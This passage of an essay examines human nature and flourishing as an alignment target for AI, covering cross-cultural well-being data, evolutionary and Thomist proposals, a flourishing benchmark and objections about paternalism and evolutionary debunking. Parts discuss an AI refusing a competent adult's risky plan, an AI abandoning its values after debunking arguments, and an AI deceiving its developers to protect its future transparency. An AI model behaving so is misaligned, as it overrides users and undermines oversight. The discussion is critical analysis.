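Chance could account for every figure in the last column. Married people also scored higher than single people in most countries, but 0.39 points lower in India and 0.35 lower in Tanzania. So "humans flourish by marrying" does not hold in every country, even as a claim about averages. Nor could an average show that a contented nun is missing anything.

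The causes of these differences are unclear. Cheerful people may find it easier to keep a job, and unhappy adults may remember their childhoods as worse than they were. VanderWeele and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could explain away the link with childhood abuse if it were associated with both abuse and later flourishing by a risk ratio of 1.74, a fairly strong association but not an extraordinary one. We also can't tell from a low score whether people are worse off because of their condition or because of how others treat them, as Barnes argued about disability. The small group of people who identified as neither men nor women averaged 6.09, about a point below everyone else, and either explanation would fit.

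Following the same people over time should help to separate causes from effects. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reported that the study had added mainland China and completed two more surveys. Of the original participants, 62.0 per cent answered the second survey and 53.6 per cent the third. Rates for the third ranged from 12.9 per cent in Hong Kong to 85.3 per cent in mainland China. People who missed the second survey tended to be younger and less educated and were more often unemployed. The researchers try to correct for this by giving more weight to similar people who stayed, but the weighted sample is still somewhat too educated.

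The study now also includes questions about how much participants value the various parts of flourishing. Researchers could use the answers to find out whether, for example, friendship helps people who care little about it, which is the comparison needed to test the human-nature reading.

### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan made the more ambitious claim, in their self-determination theory, that everyone needs autonomy, competence and relatedness to flourish. Competence is a sense of mastery and growth, and relatedness is a sense of connection with others. Autonomy means acting willingly, which is different from acting alone. A daughter who takes over the family shop acts autonomously if she does it because she believes in the shop, but not if she does it only out of fear of her father.

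The broadest recent test of this theory comes from schools. Using data on 535,512 students in 70 countries, King, Haw and Wang (2024) found that teachers' support for these three needs was associated with greater student well-being across different cultural, economic and political systems. This is evidence against the idea that autonomy is merely a Western preference. However, happy students may rate their teachers more favorably, and school is only one part of students' lives.

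Such comparisons are meaningful only if the questions measure the same thing everywhere. *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, a 2025 study of 76,597 people in 32 countries, tested a standard questionnaire in 22 languages. The questionnaire covers the satisfaction and frustration of each of the three needs, and the answers fell into the same six groups across countries. The study found partial to strong "measurement invariance", which means roughly that a given answer indicates much the same thing in Korean as in Spanish. The data came from an international survey about sex, so the respondents may not be typical. The result also shows only that psychologists can measure the three needs in many cultures. People could feel the same three things everywhere without needing them.

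*Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* (2023) provides better evidence of benefit, because it reviews studies that questioned people three times. In one group of these studies, satisfaction of the three needs statistically accounted for the link between supportive teaching and high school students' engagement. The order of events makes it more plausible that satisfying the needs did some good, although something else might have caused both the satisfaction and the engagement.

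### Measures with a theory built in

All these studies of well-being rely on self-reports, but they can still provide evidence about what benefits people, not just what people value. Being satisfied with one's life is different from believing that friendship is valuable. A man who thinks friends are a waste of time may report a better life once he has some, and his answers would then be evidence against his opinion. Self-reports can still mislead, as they did about health in Kerala.

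Researchers also have to decide what counts as flourishing before they can measure it. The index in the Global Flourishing Study includes agreement with "I always act to promote good in all circumstances" and the ability to give up happiness now for greater happiness later. If someone answers 8 to the other ten questions and 0 to these two, their average is 6.7 instead of 8, a bigger drop than the difference between the average scores of Indonesia and the United States. The index therefore can't show that kind and patient people live better, because it already counts kindness and patience as part of living well, and it doesn't resolve Foot's difficulty about people who prosper by harming others. The relationship questions depend less on a prior view of flourishing, since they measure whether people are content with the relationships they have, and a hermit who is content with having few could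 answer 10.

Weighting the answers equally is another choice. Mexico has the second-highest average without the questions about money and the fourth-highest with them. VanderWeele and colleagues accept that there is no single correct way to divide up flourishing.

The choice of countries also matters. The study includes several poor countries, such as Tanzania, but none that it classifies as low-income. In a separate Gallup poll, people in the 22 countries rated their lives at 5.91 on average, compared with 5.60 across 142 countries. People who live with war or famine might show different patterns, or show more clearly what everyone needs.

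### A short list with varying weights

The evidence supports a short list of shared needs: health, safety from abuse, freedom from severe hardship, good relationships, acceptance by the people one grows up among, and some chance to act willingly and do things well. This list overlaps with the philosophers' lists of basic goods, but the agreement is only partly independent, because psychologists who measure "eudaimonic" well-being took ideas as well as the word from Aristotle. Religious practice is a doubtful case because, although its link with flourishing was among the most consistent in the study, people might benefit from the company as much as from the worship.

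What people require to meet these needs depends on where they live. Unemployment is associated with a much worse life in the United States but a barely worse one in Kenya, where employment may mean something different. Severe hardship in childhood had no measurable effect on Swedish adults, perhaps because public services made up for some of it. Societies also weigh these goods differently. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some put family before the wider group and others did the reverse, though they could not measure this. Such a list supports at most a partial ordering. We can use it to rank a childhood without abuse above one with it, but not to decide whether the nineteen-year-old should leave university to care for a sick father.

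Evidence about what benefits people is more helpful in deciding how to treat outsiders than evidence about what people approve of. Societies all over the world approve of favouring one's own group, but in many countries people who had felt like outsiders as children were worse off as adults. Some of them may have felt excluded when they were not, but exclusion probably harms people whether or not the group approves of it. A group could accept this finding and still ask why it should care. The answer requires a further premise, that the good of outsiders matters too, which a survey of who is flourishing can't establish.

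## Proposals to align AI with human nature, 2020–2026

A developer who wants an AI system to promote human well-being also needs a premise about how it should treat people other than its user, because a system that serves one person can harm many others. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, raised this problem in a 2020 survey of possible alignment targets. He distinguished six targets: the user's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the user's behaviour reveals, the preferences the user would have if rational and well informed, the user's interests or well-being, and moral values.

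AI systems designed for these targets can respond differently to the same request. Suppose a man asks for a plan to eat nothing for a month. A system that follows instructions writes the plan. One that follows his intentions may infer that he wants to look slim at his daughter's wedding, and suggest a diet. One that relies on his behaviour may order the pizza he buys every Friday. A system aimed at his well-being would try to protect his health, even if he knew all the risks and still wanted to fast.

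Gabriel found well-being attractive as a target. He thought people could investigate it more objectively than desires, since it depends on things like nutrition, shelter, education, relationships and self-worth, and he drew on Sen and Nussbaum's work on capabilities. But he did not settle on it, because what benefits people may not be what they are entitled to. A thief may be better off after a theft, for example, and a society may gain by punishing an innocent person. Gabriel instead looked for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, an approach close to Nussbaum's later justification for her list of capabilities.

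A defender of the human-nature reading could reply that the thief does not benefit, because injustice is bad for the person who commits it. Foot held something similar about Frederick and Rosemary West, but the claim is hard to establish if the wrongdoer prospers. The claim that the victim's good matters as much as the thief's is easier to defend. AI would then aim at everyone's well-being, but this still doesn't protect the scapegoat if punishing him would prevent a riot that kills ten people. Natural law theorists protect him by ruling out attacks on innocent people, whatever the benefits. Gabriel's objection therefore shows that an account of well-being needs principles of justice alongside it, but leaves open whether human nature could supply those too.

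### Human values as evolved preferences

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes a biological definition of "human values". Its author, a scientist and engineer, posted it in late 2025 on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. The definition is intended for value learning, in which an AI system whose goal is already to serve human values has to find out what they are.

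Such a system needs to know what it is looking for. The best-known suggestion is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", from 2004. The system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act on the wishes that converge. The author complains that nobody can tell whether the wishes would converge at all, or whether they would converge on a single answer. His alternative runs as follows:

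1. Evolution shaped what social animals want, just as it shaped their bodies.
2. Humans therefore share a set of evolved preferences about outcomes.
3. "Human values" means those preferences.
4. An AI system is aligned if its goals are the same as those preferences, or at least always compatible with them.

His examples of these preferences include flowers, seashores and temperatures around 75°F, as well as truth, honesty and freedom within limits. Some evolved preferences serve an individual and his relatives, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault in town. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that this money belongs to someone else. The author considers these compromises a very important part of human values and describes them using evolutionary moral psychology, the study of how moral intuitions evolved.

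He doesn't expect evolved preferences to rank every outcome. Killing everyone is clearly wrong by human moral intuitions, but those intuitions are much less clear about how to balance individual freedom against social cohesion. They provide only a partial ordering of outcomes, so many utility functions (which assign higher numbers to better outcomes) fit them. An aligned system could use any of these functions, and the definition doesn't settle questions on which people disagree.

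An account of human values can also include conditions. Suppose researchers found that people who grew up in dangerous societies consistently gave more weight to social cohesion, and that this tendency was an adaptation. The account would then include this greater weight on cohesion, but only for people who grew up in danger. An AI system could advise a war survivor and someone raised in peace differently without treating either as mistaken.

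This definition combines what is common among humans with what evolution explains, much as Machery's notion of human nature does. It also offers a simple answer to the objection that humanity holds no values. Individual people hold them, and their preferences are similar because people inherited similar dispositions, so no collective decision is needed. But the author restricts "human values" to what the great majority share, and someone has to decide how large a majority is enough. He leaves open what to do if 2 per cent of people (about 160 million) to 4 per cent turned out to have different genetic variants. If their variants made them indifferent to company, for example, the definition would not settle whether an AI system should respect that or treat them like everyone else.

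One reader objected that human values conflict with one another and include ambition and the wish to dominate, and thought that deriving values from evolution would lead to tribalism. The author accepted that this was true of life on the savannah. He replied that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, intelligent people should count the whole species as their tribe, because the old tendency to favour a small group has become maladaptive. This is good advice, but it corrects an evolved preference on the basis of its consequences, while the definition only equated human values with evolved preferences.

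The love of sugar and fat poses the same problem. It helped people when food was scarce and now contributes to diabetes. The author admits that evolutionary psychology does not determine whether an AI system should respect the craving or the wish to stay healthy. He relies instead on a limited form of Yudkowsky's proposal, in which the system discusses with people what they would want if they knew more. When another reader pointed out that this builds on Yudkowsky's idea rather than replacing it, he agreed that his subtitle oversimplified by promising an alternative. The definition could still give research a clearer starting point, but settling cases where evolved preferences harm the people who have them requires reflection.

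### A target that nobody chooses

Thomists, the modern followers of Aquinas, would object that the evolutionary definition is wrong to start from what people want. They can argue for a different alignment target by asking what makes any target the right one. Two companies might both train their systems to tell the truth, one because users prefer it and the other because its board made a rule. If the users came to prefer flattery and the board changed the rule, neither company would still have a reason to object to a system that lies.

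A Thomist could develop this into a general argument against basing alignment on what people want or decide:

1. People's preferences shift with mood and wording, and people sometimes want things that harm them.
2. Developers can try to correct preferences by asking what people would want if they were wiser. But they then need a standard of wisdom, which must either be another preference or come from somewhere else.
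3. Rules have authority only because someone chose them, so whoever gains the power to rewrite the rules also gains their authority.
4. A sound target must therefore rest on something that nobody chooses.
5. The natures of things provide this. A heart that can't pump blood is defective whatever anyone thinks of it, and isolation is bad for humans in the same way.

Biology, psychology and history would help show what is good for humans. But the Thomist would not turn these findings into a specification for an AI system, because people dispute any ranking of goods and a clever system may satisfy the wording of a list while defeating its purpose. The system should instead come to understand what humans are like and what benefits them, and act on that understanding, as a good nurse notices that a patient is frightened even though fear is not on her checklist.

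The second step is a strong objection to Yudkowsky's proposal, since "the people we wish we were" might include people who wish to be more ruthless. The third is less convincing. Agreements can have authority that doesn't come from power, as the neighbour's promise to help with the widow's harvest does. A natural standard also wouldn't prevent powerful people from misusing a system. Aristotle believed he was describing nature when he defended slavery, and a government that controlled an AI system's training could teach it a false account of human nature as easily as a bad rule. A natural standard would give critics a useful basis for saying that the government is mistaken, but it wouldn't stop the government.

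Developers also probably could not do without a specification. They shape a system's behaviour partly by grading its answers, and graders need some idea of which answer shows a better understanding of the human good. If graders consistently prefer answers that tell students to put family first, the system will learn to rank family above study without anyone having written that ranking down, which makes it harder for critics to challenge than a written list.

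Aristotle's ethics could also guide how an AI system reasons. *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, draws on *eudaimonia* for a model of rational action that does not strictly separate means from ends. In this model, an action belongs to a valued practice roughly as a note belongs to a melody. An AI tutor that reasoned this way would treat honest explanation as part of good teaching, and would not drop it whenever a trick raised test scores faster. This fits the Thomist's preference for understanding over lists. Developers would still have to decide which practices are good for people, because harmful practices such as blackmail can also involve skills and traditions.

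The Catholic Church, which has long taught natural law, has also taken up AI. According to the Vatican's bulletin *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the pope signed this letter "on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence" on 15 May 2026. That day was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of industrial workers. Leo XIII applied natural law to employment contracts, arguing that natural justice entitles a worker to a wage he can live on, even if need has driven him to accept less. The worker's consent therefore did not settle whether the terms were just. By the same reasoning, clicking "I agree" does not settle whether an AI system is good for the user.

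### How the two proposals differ

The evolutionary proposal describes preferences, while the Thomist proposal prescribes what people and AI systems should pursue. The two can overlap a great deal, including on health, companionship and preventing human extinction, but they differ in other cases.

| Case | Evolved preferences | Thomist natural law |
|---|---|---|
| Craving for sugar | A human value, which reflection may overrule | A desire that reason should govern for the sake of health |
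| Favouring one's own group unfairly | A human value, if evolution explains it and most people share it | Unjust, however common it is |
| Societies that balance freedom and cohesion differently | No ranking, or a conditional one | Both may be reasonable, or one may be mistaken |
| Evidence that would change the target | A supposed preference is not shared, or did not evolve | A supposed good does not benefit people |

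The evolutionary proposal avoids Hume's is–ought gap by making no moral claims. But it still needs a bridging premise about what an AI system ought to do, and it takes one from engineering: people make tools to benefit people, and for AI the customers are all of humanity. Most developers would accept this premise, at least in public. But it is still a choice about whom to serve, and some firms choose differently, such as a firm that builds weapons for one army.

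For the Thomist, if friendship is good for humans, people already have a reason to protect it, and the developer doesn't need to add one. But it is harder to test whether something is good than whether people want it, and natural law theorists have confidently made many mistakes. The evolutionary definition is easier to check but gives much less basis for criticising what people already want.

### Three options for a student

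Both proposals can leave options unranked, though for the Thomist one this assumes Finnis is right that basic goods have no common measure. The example below returns to the nineteen-year-old with the sick father and assumes that only two goods are at stake. The scores are invented, and "friendship" includes family.

| Option | Knowledge | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
| A: stay at university | 3 | 1 |
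| B: go home and nurse the father | 1 | 3 |
| C: leave university and live alone elsewhere | 1 | 1 |

One option beats another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A beats C because it offers more knowledge and as much friendship, and B beats C because it offers more friendship and as much knowledge. Neither A nor B beats the other.

Someone could force a ranking by giving knowledge a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and friendship the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. The totals are then:

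- A: 3*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 2*w*
- B: *w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 − 2*w*
- C: *w* + (1 − *w*) = 1

C ranks last whatever the weight. A ranks first if *w* is more than one half, and B does if it is less. Each choice of *w* gives a different utility function, and all of them fit the partial ordering. If a developer sets *w* at 0.6, A scores 2.2 and B scores 1.8. That result depends on the 0.6, which the developer made up, so it does not show that A is better for the student.

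An AI system that respects the partial ordering should advise against C, but also check whether the scores leave something out, such as the student's need to escape a violent home. It should explain what the student would gain and lose under A and under B, and leave that choice to the student. It could also look for better options. If the university let the student take the same courses from home, the result might be close to (3, 3), which beats both A and B. Finding such an option would help the student more than any argument about whether knowledge or family matters more.

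Being unranked is different from being equal. If A and B were equal, a slight improvement in A would make it better than B. But if the university offers a better course, raising A to (4, 1), A still provides less friendship than B, so the two remain unranked. An AI system that treated them as tied could do harm over a series of decisions. Suppose it helps the student move from A to B in September, and in October from B to a weak evening course far from home, which scores (2, 1). The evening course is unranked against B, so neither move was to a worse option. Yet the student now has less knowledge than under A and no more friendship. To avoid this, the system has to keep track of the options the student has given up and point out when a new one is worse than any of them.

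### Flourishing on the user's terms

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose, roughly, that developers let people choose their own idea of a good life, just as the student is free to choose between A and B. The group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that alignment research has focused on preventing harm, much as psychology once focused on mental illness, and that a system can meet every safety requirement and still be bad for the people who use it. Training on users' preferences doesn't solve this, because users may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding.

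Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to remain safe and to support human and ecological flourishing in a way that is "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored". "Polycentric" means that many legitimate bodies would oversee the systems, rather than a single company or government. They compare a good system to a doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client and gives advice but lets the client decide.

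Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish four families of theories about well-being. Hedonic theories identify it with happiness, and conative theories with getting what one wants. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as relationships and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. Perfectionist theories, which include Aristotle's, emphasise the excellent use of characteristic human capacities. Laukkonen and colleagues combine these theories and expect their elements to support one another, with virtue helping people reach worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. This often happens, but the farm boy who refused to join the SS had to choose between virtue and nearly everything else. The combined theories give a system the least guidance in cases like his, where the elements conflict.

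The group's main worry is paternalism. A system that promotes flourishing could contain hidden moral assumptions and steer everyone towards a narrow set of values. The group would therefore let users and communities decide what their systems pursue. Suppose a man asks his AI system to keep him from gambling after midnight. If he asks for betting odds at one in the morning, the system can refuse because he authorised it to. The same refusal would impose the company's judgement on him if the company had decided on its own that he should gamble less.

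This distinction is useful, but the man may withdraw his permission at one in the morning. The system then has to choose between his earlier wish and his present one. An account of what is good for him could favour the earlier wish. Without such an account, the system needs a rule about which wishes count, such as a day's delay before any change takes effect, and he would have to agree to the rule in advance.

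Laukkonen and colleagues would like the underlying AI models to reflect universal values where possible, with communities adapting them to local ones. A society that prizes female seclusion might adapt a model to its own idea of flourishing, and a young woman there might ask it how to apply for a job in another city. The model may discourage her if the community has the final word, but if the decision is hers, the community's adaptation has little effect. To apply the proposal, someone must say which values are universal, and the short list of needs that cross-cultural research supports wouldn't settle how much independence from her family a daughter should have.

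Unlike Yudkowsky, the group does not assume that people's ideas of a good life will converge. Their proposal therefore accommodates people who differ from the norm, since a contented nun or a Deaf signer can tell the system what a good life means to her. The group also holds that some preferences are better than others. But if users and communities choose the goals, most of the content comes from the values people hold and little from human nature.

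### Scoring AI on human flourishing

Testing whether a system supports flourishing requires a more definite account of what flourishing is. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark for this purpose in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*. Most of them work at Gloo or a partner firm, Valkyrie Intelligence, and some contributors are from Biblica. Gloo builds data and AI tools for faith-based and mission-driven organisations (Axios, *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values*, 2026).

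The benchmark covers character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The first six come from the Harvard programme behind the index in the Global Flourishing Study. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs that programme, treats religious community as a path to flourishing rather than as one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a seventh dimension, citing its importance to millions of people and research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. The company that designed the benchmark thus took a position on whether religion makes a life better or only deserves protection, a question on which Finnis and Nussbaum disagreed.

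The test has 1,229 questions. More than three quarters have fixed answers, many from existing tests of subjects such as medicine, philosophy and world religions. The others ask for advice in realistic situations, and a second AI model grades the replies. Acting as an expert in one of the seven dimensions, this judge answers 25 weighted yes-or-no questions, such as whether the advice is actionable. The scoring formula scales the total proportionally, so that the maximum of 32.5 becomes 100. A reply that promotes harmful behaviour loses 100 points, enough to reduce any score to zero. Judges also grade replies on other dimensions that seem relevant, so advice about a pension can earn credit for suggesting a talk with one's spouse.

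A model therefore has three scores for each dimension: one for questions with fixed answers, one for advice on that dimension, and one for how its other advice bears on it. The benchmark combines these three scores, and then the scores for the seven dimensions, using a geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. This penalises a model heavily for one bad score. In the first tests, OpenAI's o3 came top with 72, although it scored only 43 for faith. Its other six scores alone would have given it 78.

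The geometric mean also compares options that a partial ordering leaves unranked. If someone applied it to the student's options, A and B would tie at the square root of 3, about 1.7, and an option at (2, 2) would beat both. The benchmark never makes this comparison, because it grades AI models rather than lives. But a developer who trained a system to raise such a score would build into it an assumption about how much of one good makes up for a loss of another.

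More than a fifth of the questions depend on public opinion. They come from "Moral Scenarios", part of a widely used AI test from 2020, and ask which of two actions would be clearly wrong by ordinary moral standards in the United States as of that year. A model can answer them correctly only by knowing what Americans in general thought. On average, the first 28 models got 32 per cent of these questions right, while the judges gave the models' written advice on character 87 out of 100. These scores are so far apart that they are unlikely to measure the same thing.

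The latest results are from June 2026, when Gloo tested 36 models on the general benchmark and on a Christian version. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) gives these figures:

| | General version | Christian version |
|---|---|---|
| Highest overall score | 83–84 (four OpenAI models) | 78 (GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2) |
| Change in average health score | – | 6 points lower |
| Change in average faith score | – | 30 points lower |

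No model reached 90 on the Christian version. Hilliard and colleagues had set 90 as the threshold for strong alignment in the original test and called that threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

The Christian version keeps the seven dimensions but grades replies by criteria such as biblical grounding and theological coherence, according to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative*. Every model scored lower on this version. Gloo concludes that current models are not neutral about values and lean towards secular assumptions. That seems fair for many of their replies, but a version with Buddhist or atheist judges would presumably expose other leanings. The gap between the two versions was smaller for health, which fits the evidence that people agree more about bodily needs than about religion. For meaning and faith, naming the goods does little to determine the score, and much of it depends on who writes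 the criteria.

The scores are also unstable. GPT-5.1 answered 83 per cent of the fixed character questions correctly in December 2025 and 37 per cent in June 2026, with the same test configuration. Gloo considers these questions a weak part of the test and plans to improve them. The judges are two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which may favour other OpenAI models, and Gloo cannot control changes that OpenAI makes to them. The average faith score on the Christian version was 50, which implies about 80 on the general version, compared with an average of 35 in the 2025 tests. Newer models may be better at discussing religion, but so large a rise could also reflect changes in the test or its judges.

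Even a stable benchmark of this kind would measure only what AI models write. A model could give excellent advice about friendship and still leave its users lonelier if they talked to it every evening instead of seeing their friends. To find out whether a system helps people flourish, researchers would have to follow its users over several years and compare them with similar people who don't use it.

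## Authority, knowledge and the non-human agent: objections to the AI target

An AI system would have no right to overrule its users even if years of research showed that it improved their lives. Suppose a sixty-year-old climber with a weak heart asks an AI system to plan a solo winter ascent. Her cardiologist has told her the climb could kill her. She understands the danger, has thought about it for months and still wants to go. The system refuses because life and health are basic human goods, and it suggests a walking holiday.

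On the human-nature reading, health is good for the woman whatever anyone thinks. But somebody had to write health into the system's aims and rank it above achievement, and the company then had to apply that ranking to her, although she rejects it. Even if the human good doesn't depend on anyone valuing it, people made these decisions, and she can ask what entitled them to decide for her.

Being right about values would not be enough to justify imposing them. A surgeon who knows that an operation would save a patient's life still has no right to operate if the patient refuses. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who helped write Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, argues that even if some values were objectively true, this would not make it right to brainwash people into holding them. Christians, likewise, can believe their religion is true without endorsing inquisitions.

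MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises a 2025 article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov on three ways of giving AI systems values: crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and training on a written constitution. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods sufficiently justifies a controversial answer or makes it politically legitimate. A sound account of human nature might justify such an answer, but the answer would still lack legitimacy because nobody authorised the developer to act on that account.

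The company could answer that it has only declined to help, and that the climber can still buy a map. This is fair as long as she can get help elsewhere. If a few AI systems handled most bookings, insurance and route-finding, a refusal would work much like a ban, and one company's ranking of human goods would apply to millions of people.

### Does counting autonomy as a good protect the climber?

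A defender of the human-nature reading can reply that running one's own life is part of the human good. Finnis, Nussbaum, and Deci and Ryan all include a version of it in their lists. A system that overrides the climber damages one human good to protect another, so its designers have misunderstood the standard they claim to follow.

This reply limits paternalism less than it seems to. If practical reason and health have no common measure, helping her and refusing may be unranked, like the student's choice between university and home. A partial ordering would then leave the system free to refuse, rather than require it to respect her choice.

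Finnis has a stronger argument. He thinks attacking a basic good is worse than failing to protect one. If the system lied to the climber about the weather, or froze her bank card so that she couldn't buy equipment, it would be attacking her practical reason, whereas if it helped her, it would only be failing to protect her health. Finnis can therefore condemn the lie and the frozen card, however much they would benefit her heart. But a plain refusal is also only a failure to help, so his distinction permits it. Nussbaum's approach favours the climber more clearly. Nussbaum thinks governments owe people the opportunity to be healthy, and the climber has that opportunity and is choosing not to use it.

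Autonomy can also be a reason to interfere. A system might refuse to help someone try a highly addictive drug because addiction would damage his ability to make later choices. But the climber's death would end her choices too, so without some limit this argument would justify stopping every dangerous sport. The usual limit is to interfere only when the person isn't competent to choose, and the test of competence must not depend on the choice itself. If the system treats the wish to climb as proof that she isn't thinking clearly, nobody could count as competent to make a risky choice. The system should ask whether she can describe the danger, has considered alternatives and gives the same answer a week later.

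*After Orthogonality*, Peli Grietzer's essay in The Gradient, suggests a better role for the system. It describes "support practices", such as coaching and couples therapy, which serve an activity that belongs to someone else. Each has its own ethics, which includes respecting the self-determination of the people it serves. A good mountaineering coach would talk frankly about the climber's heart, propose a partner, an easier route and a fixed time for turning back, and accept that whether to climb is her decision. A system that acted like this coach could do a lot for her health without deciding that health matters more than achievement.

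### Can people trust evolved beliefs about the good?

The climber might also ask how anyone knows what is good for humans. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, argue that alignment researchers can't avoid this question. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you are no longer justified in holding it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

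Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection like the pill:

1. Natural selection shaped some or all of our values.
2. Selection favours what helps organisms reproduce, whether or not it is truly good.
3. So we are not justified in trusting the values that selection gave us.

Some philosophers, including Sharon Street, apply evolutionary debunking arguments to all values, at least if moral truths are supposed to be independent of people's attitudes. Others apply them more narrowly. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for instance, argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence.

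If the most sweeping version of the argument is right, nobody can make even a reasonable guess about what an AI system should aim at. Developers can't avoid this problem by telling the system to do whatever is truly good, because the argument also casts doubt on the judgement that this is the right instruction. Dale and Saad don't claim that the argument succeeds, and they call the standing of such arguments extremely controversial. But they think that even an unsound argument matters if it should lower people's confidence in their values, or if an AI system comes to accept it.

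*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* defines human values as evolved preferences, so evidence that a preference evolved only confirms that it is a human value. But a debunker can still ask why anyone should trust the judgement that AI should serve those preferences. Dale and Saad also point out that people may prefer to take debunking arguments into account. A man who learns that his dislike of foreigners is left over from ancient rivalries may want to be rid of it, and a system that serves his preferences must then decide which one to follow. The evolutionary proposal calls for a "theory of errors" to explain when people are wrong about their values, for example because they live in unfamiliar conditions. Such a theory could count the craving for sugar as an error, but it would give less reason to reject a prejudice that still helps a family get ahead.

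Natural law is more vulnerable to evolutionary debunking because its defenders claim that some things are good whether or not people are disposed to want them. A debunker can say that people who found company worthless left fewer descendants, so friendship would seem self-evidently good to us even if it weren't. Finnis can't answer by repeating that he never derived the basic goods from inclinations, since the debunker is questioning the insight by which he thinks we grasp those goods.

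His best reply is that for some goods, selection and truth are connected. A child who touches a hot stove feels pain and pulls her hand away. Selection favoured this reaction because burns damage the body, and if such damage is bad for a living thing, pain is a fairly reliable guide to what is bad for it. The pill had no such connection with facts about baobabs. This reply suits the human-nature reading particularly well, since on that reading an organism's good depends on how it lives.

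A debunker will object that the reply assumes bodily damage is bad, which is the kind of value judgement they distrust. But debunkers need value judgements too. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova presents them with a dilemma: either evolution gives us no reason to worry about our moral beliefs, or it does but we can correct them. To show that selection has led people away from the moral truth, one needs some idea of what that truth is, so someone who sets aside every moral belief at once can't tell whether selection has misled anybody.

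The connection between selection and what is good is strong for food, warmth and injury, but much weaker for beliefs about whose good matters, because selection favoured people who cared most about their own children and allies. Natural lawyers might welcome a narrow debunking argument. They have trouble explaining why power isn't on their lists of basic goods, and could say that people value it only because powerful ancestors had more children. But parental love has the same kind of origin. Dale and Saad raise this problem for AI, since a system that learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice came from tribal instincts might go on to reject the importance of friends and family. An evolutionary origin is therefore not enough by itself to remove anything from the list. A more useful test is whether people live better with the supposed good than without it.

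### What if an AI system debunks its own values?

An AI system might first encounter these arguments after its release. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by deleting the relevant ideas from its training data. The ideas are scattered everywhere, and a clever system might notice the gap and infer that its developers were hiding good reasons for it to change its values.

On one view, an AI system that changes its values too little is better than one that changes them too much, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous one safe. The proposed safeguard is a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which can act only if most or all of its members agree. In one suggested test, developers would give the members fabricated evidence that people think premature death is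 bad only because of how humans evolved. The members would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. If the vote had to be unanimous, a single refusal would block the killing.

This design favours doing nothing, which Dale and Saad admit is a poor policy in settings such as highway driving. It would also fail if all the members made the same mistake. That is a real danger in their simplest version, which uses three copies of one model with different philosophical opinions.

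### Why should an AI care about the human good?

For Foot, each rational species has its own standard of practical reason. An AI system is therefore in the same position as Woodcock's intelligent aliens, and the human standard does not bind it.

An AI system could still learn what to promote by studying human nature, just as a vet learns what is good for horses by studying them, without being a horse. But facts about horses don't explain why the vet should treat a sick one. Similarly, an account of the human good can be correct without giving an AI system any reason to care about that good.

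The simplest answer is that designers supply the motive through training, much as a manufacturer decides what a toaster is for. This might be enough in practice, but the motive is only as good as the designers, who could just as well train a system to deceive voters. A capable system might also come to doubt its values because it would know that humans had shaped them, often for their own convenience. Dale and Saad compare such a system to a child with a strict religious upbringing, who may set her doubts aside until she reaches a place where she can think freely.

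The comparison with the pill has limits. Discovering the pill takes away the justification for a belief about trees, but a mother who learns that hormones strengthened her love for her baby has not discovered that the love was a mistake. If an AI system simply wants people to be well, learning where that wish came from need not weaken it. The wish is less secure if the system has it only because it believes that human well-being is objectively important.

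Another answer, which goes back to Kant, is that reason requires every rational agent to respect others. On this view, the duty not to harm people would bind an AI system because it reasons. Human nature would still matter, because the system would need facts about humans to know that isolating a child is harmful. This avoids the strange conclusion that cruelty is wrong only for humans. But agents don't always do what reason requires. Callicles reasons well enough to argue with Socrates, and he still admires people who dominate others. A developer needs a system that acts well, and proving that bad behavior is irrational doesn't ensure that.

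### Promoting kindness kindly

Grietzer suggests that an AI system could have virtues of its own. Grietzer sees kindness and honesty as practices that people promote by engaging in them. Someone who cares about honesty tries to make the world more honest by honest means, which the essay calls promoting "x x-ingly". An AI system that only wanted to maximise its transparency over its lifetime might instead deceive its developers today to stop them from making it less transparent tomorrow.

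The Gradient's essay also sketches a way to calculate such choices. The agent scores each action for how honest it is, up to some limit, and adds a score for how much honesty it expects in its own later actions, up to a lower limit. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3, numbers invented for illustration.

| Action | Honesty now | Later honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with complete frankness | 9 | 1 | 10 |
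| Answer a little less fully, and keep the user's trust | 8 | 3 | 11 |
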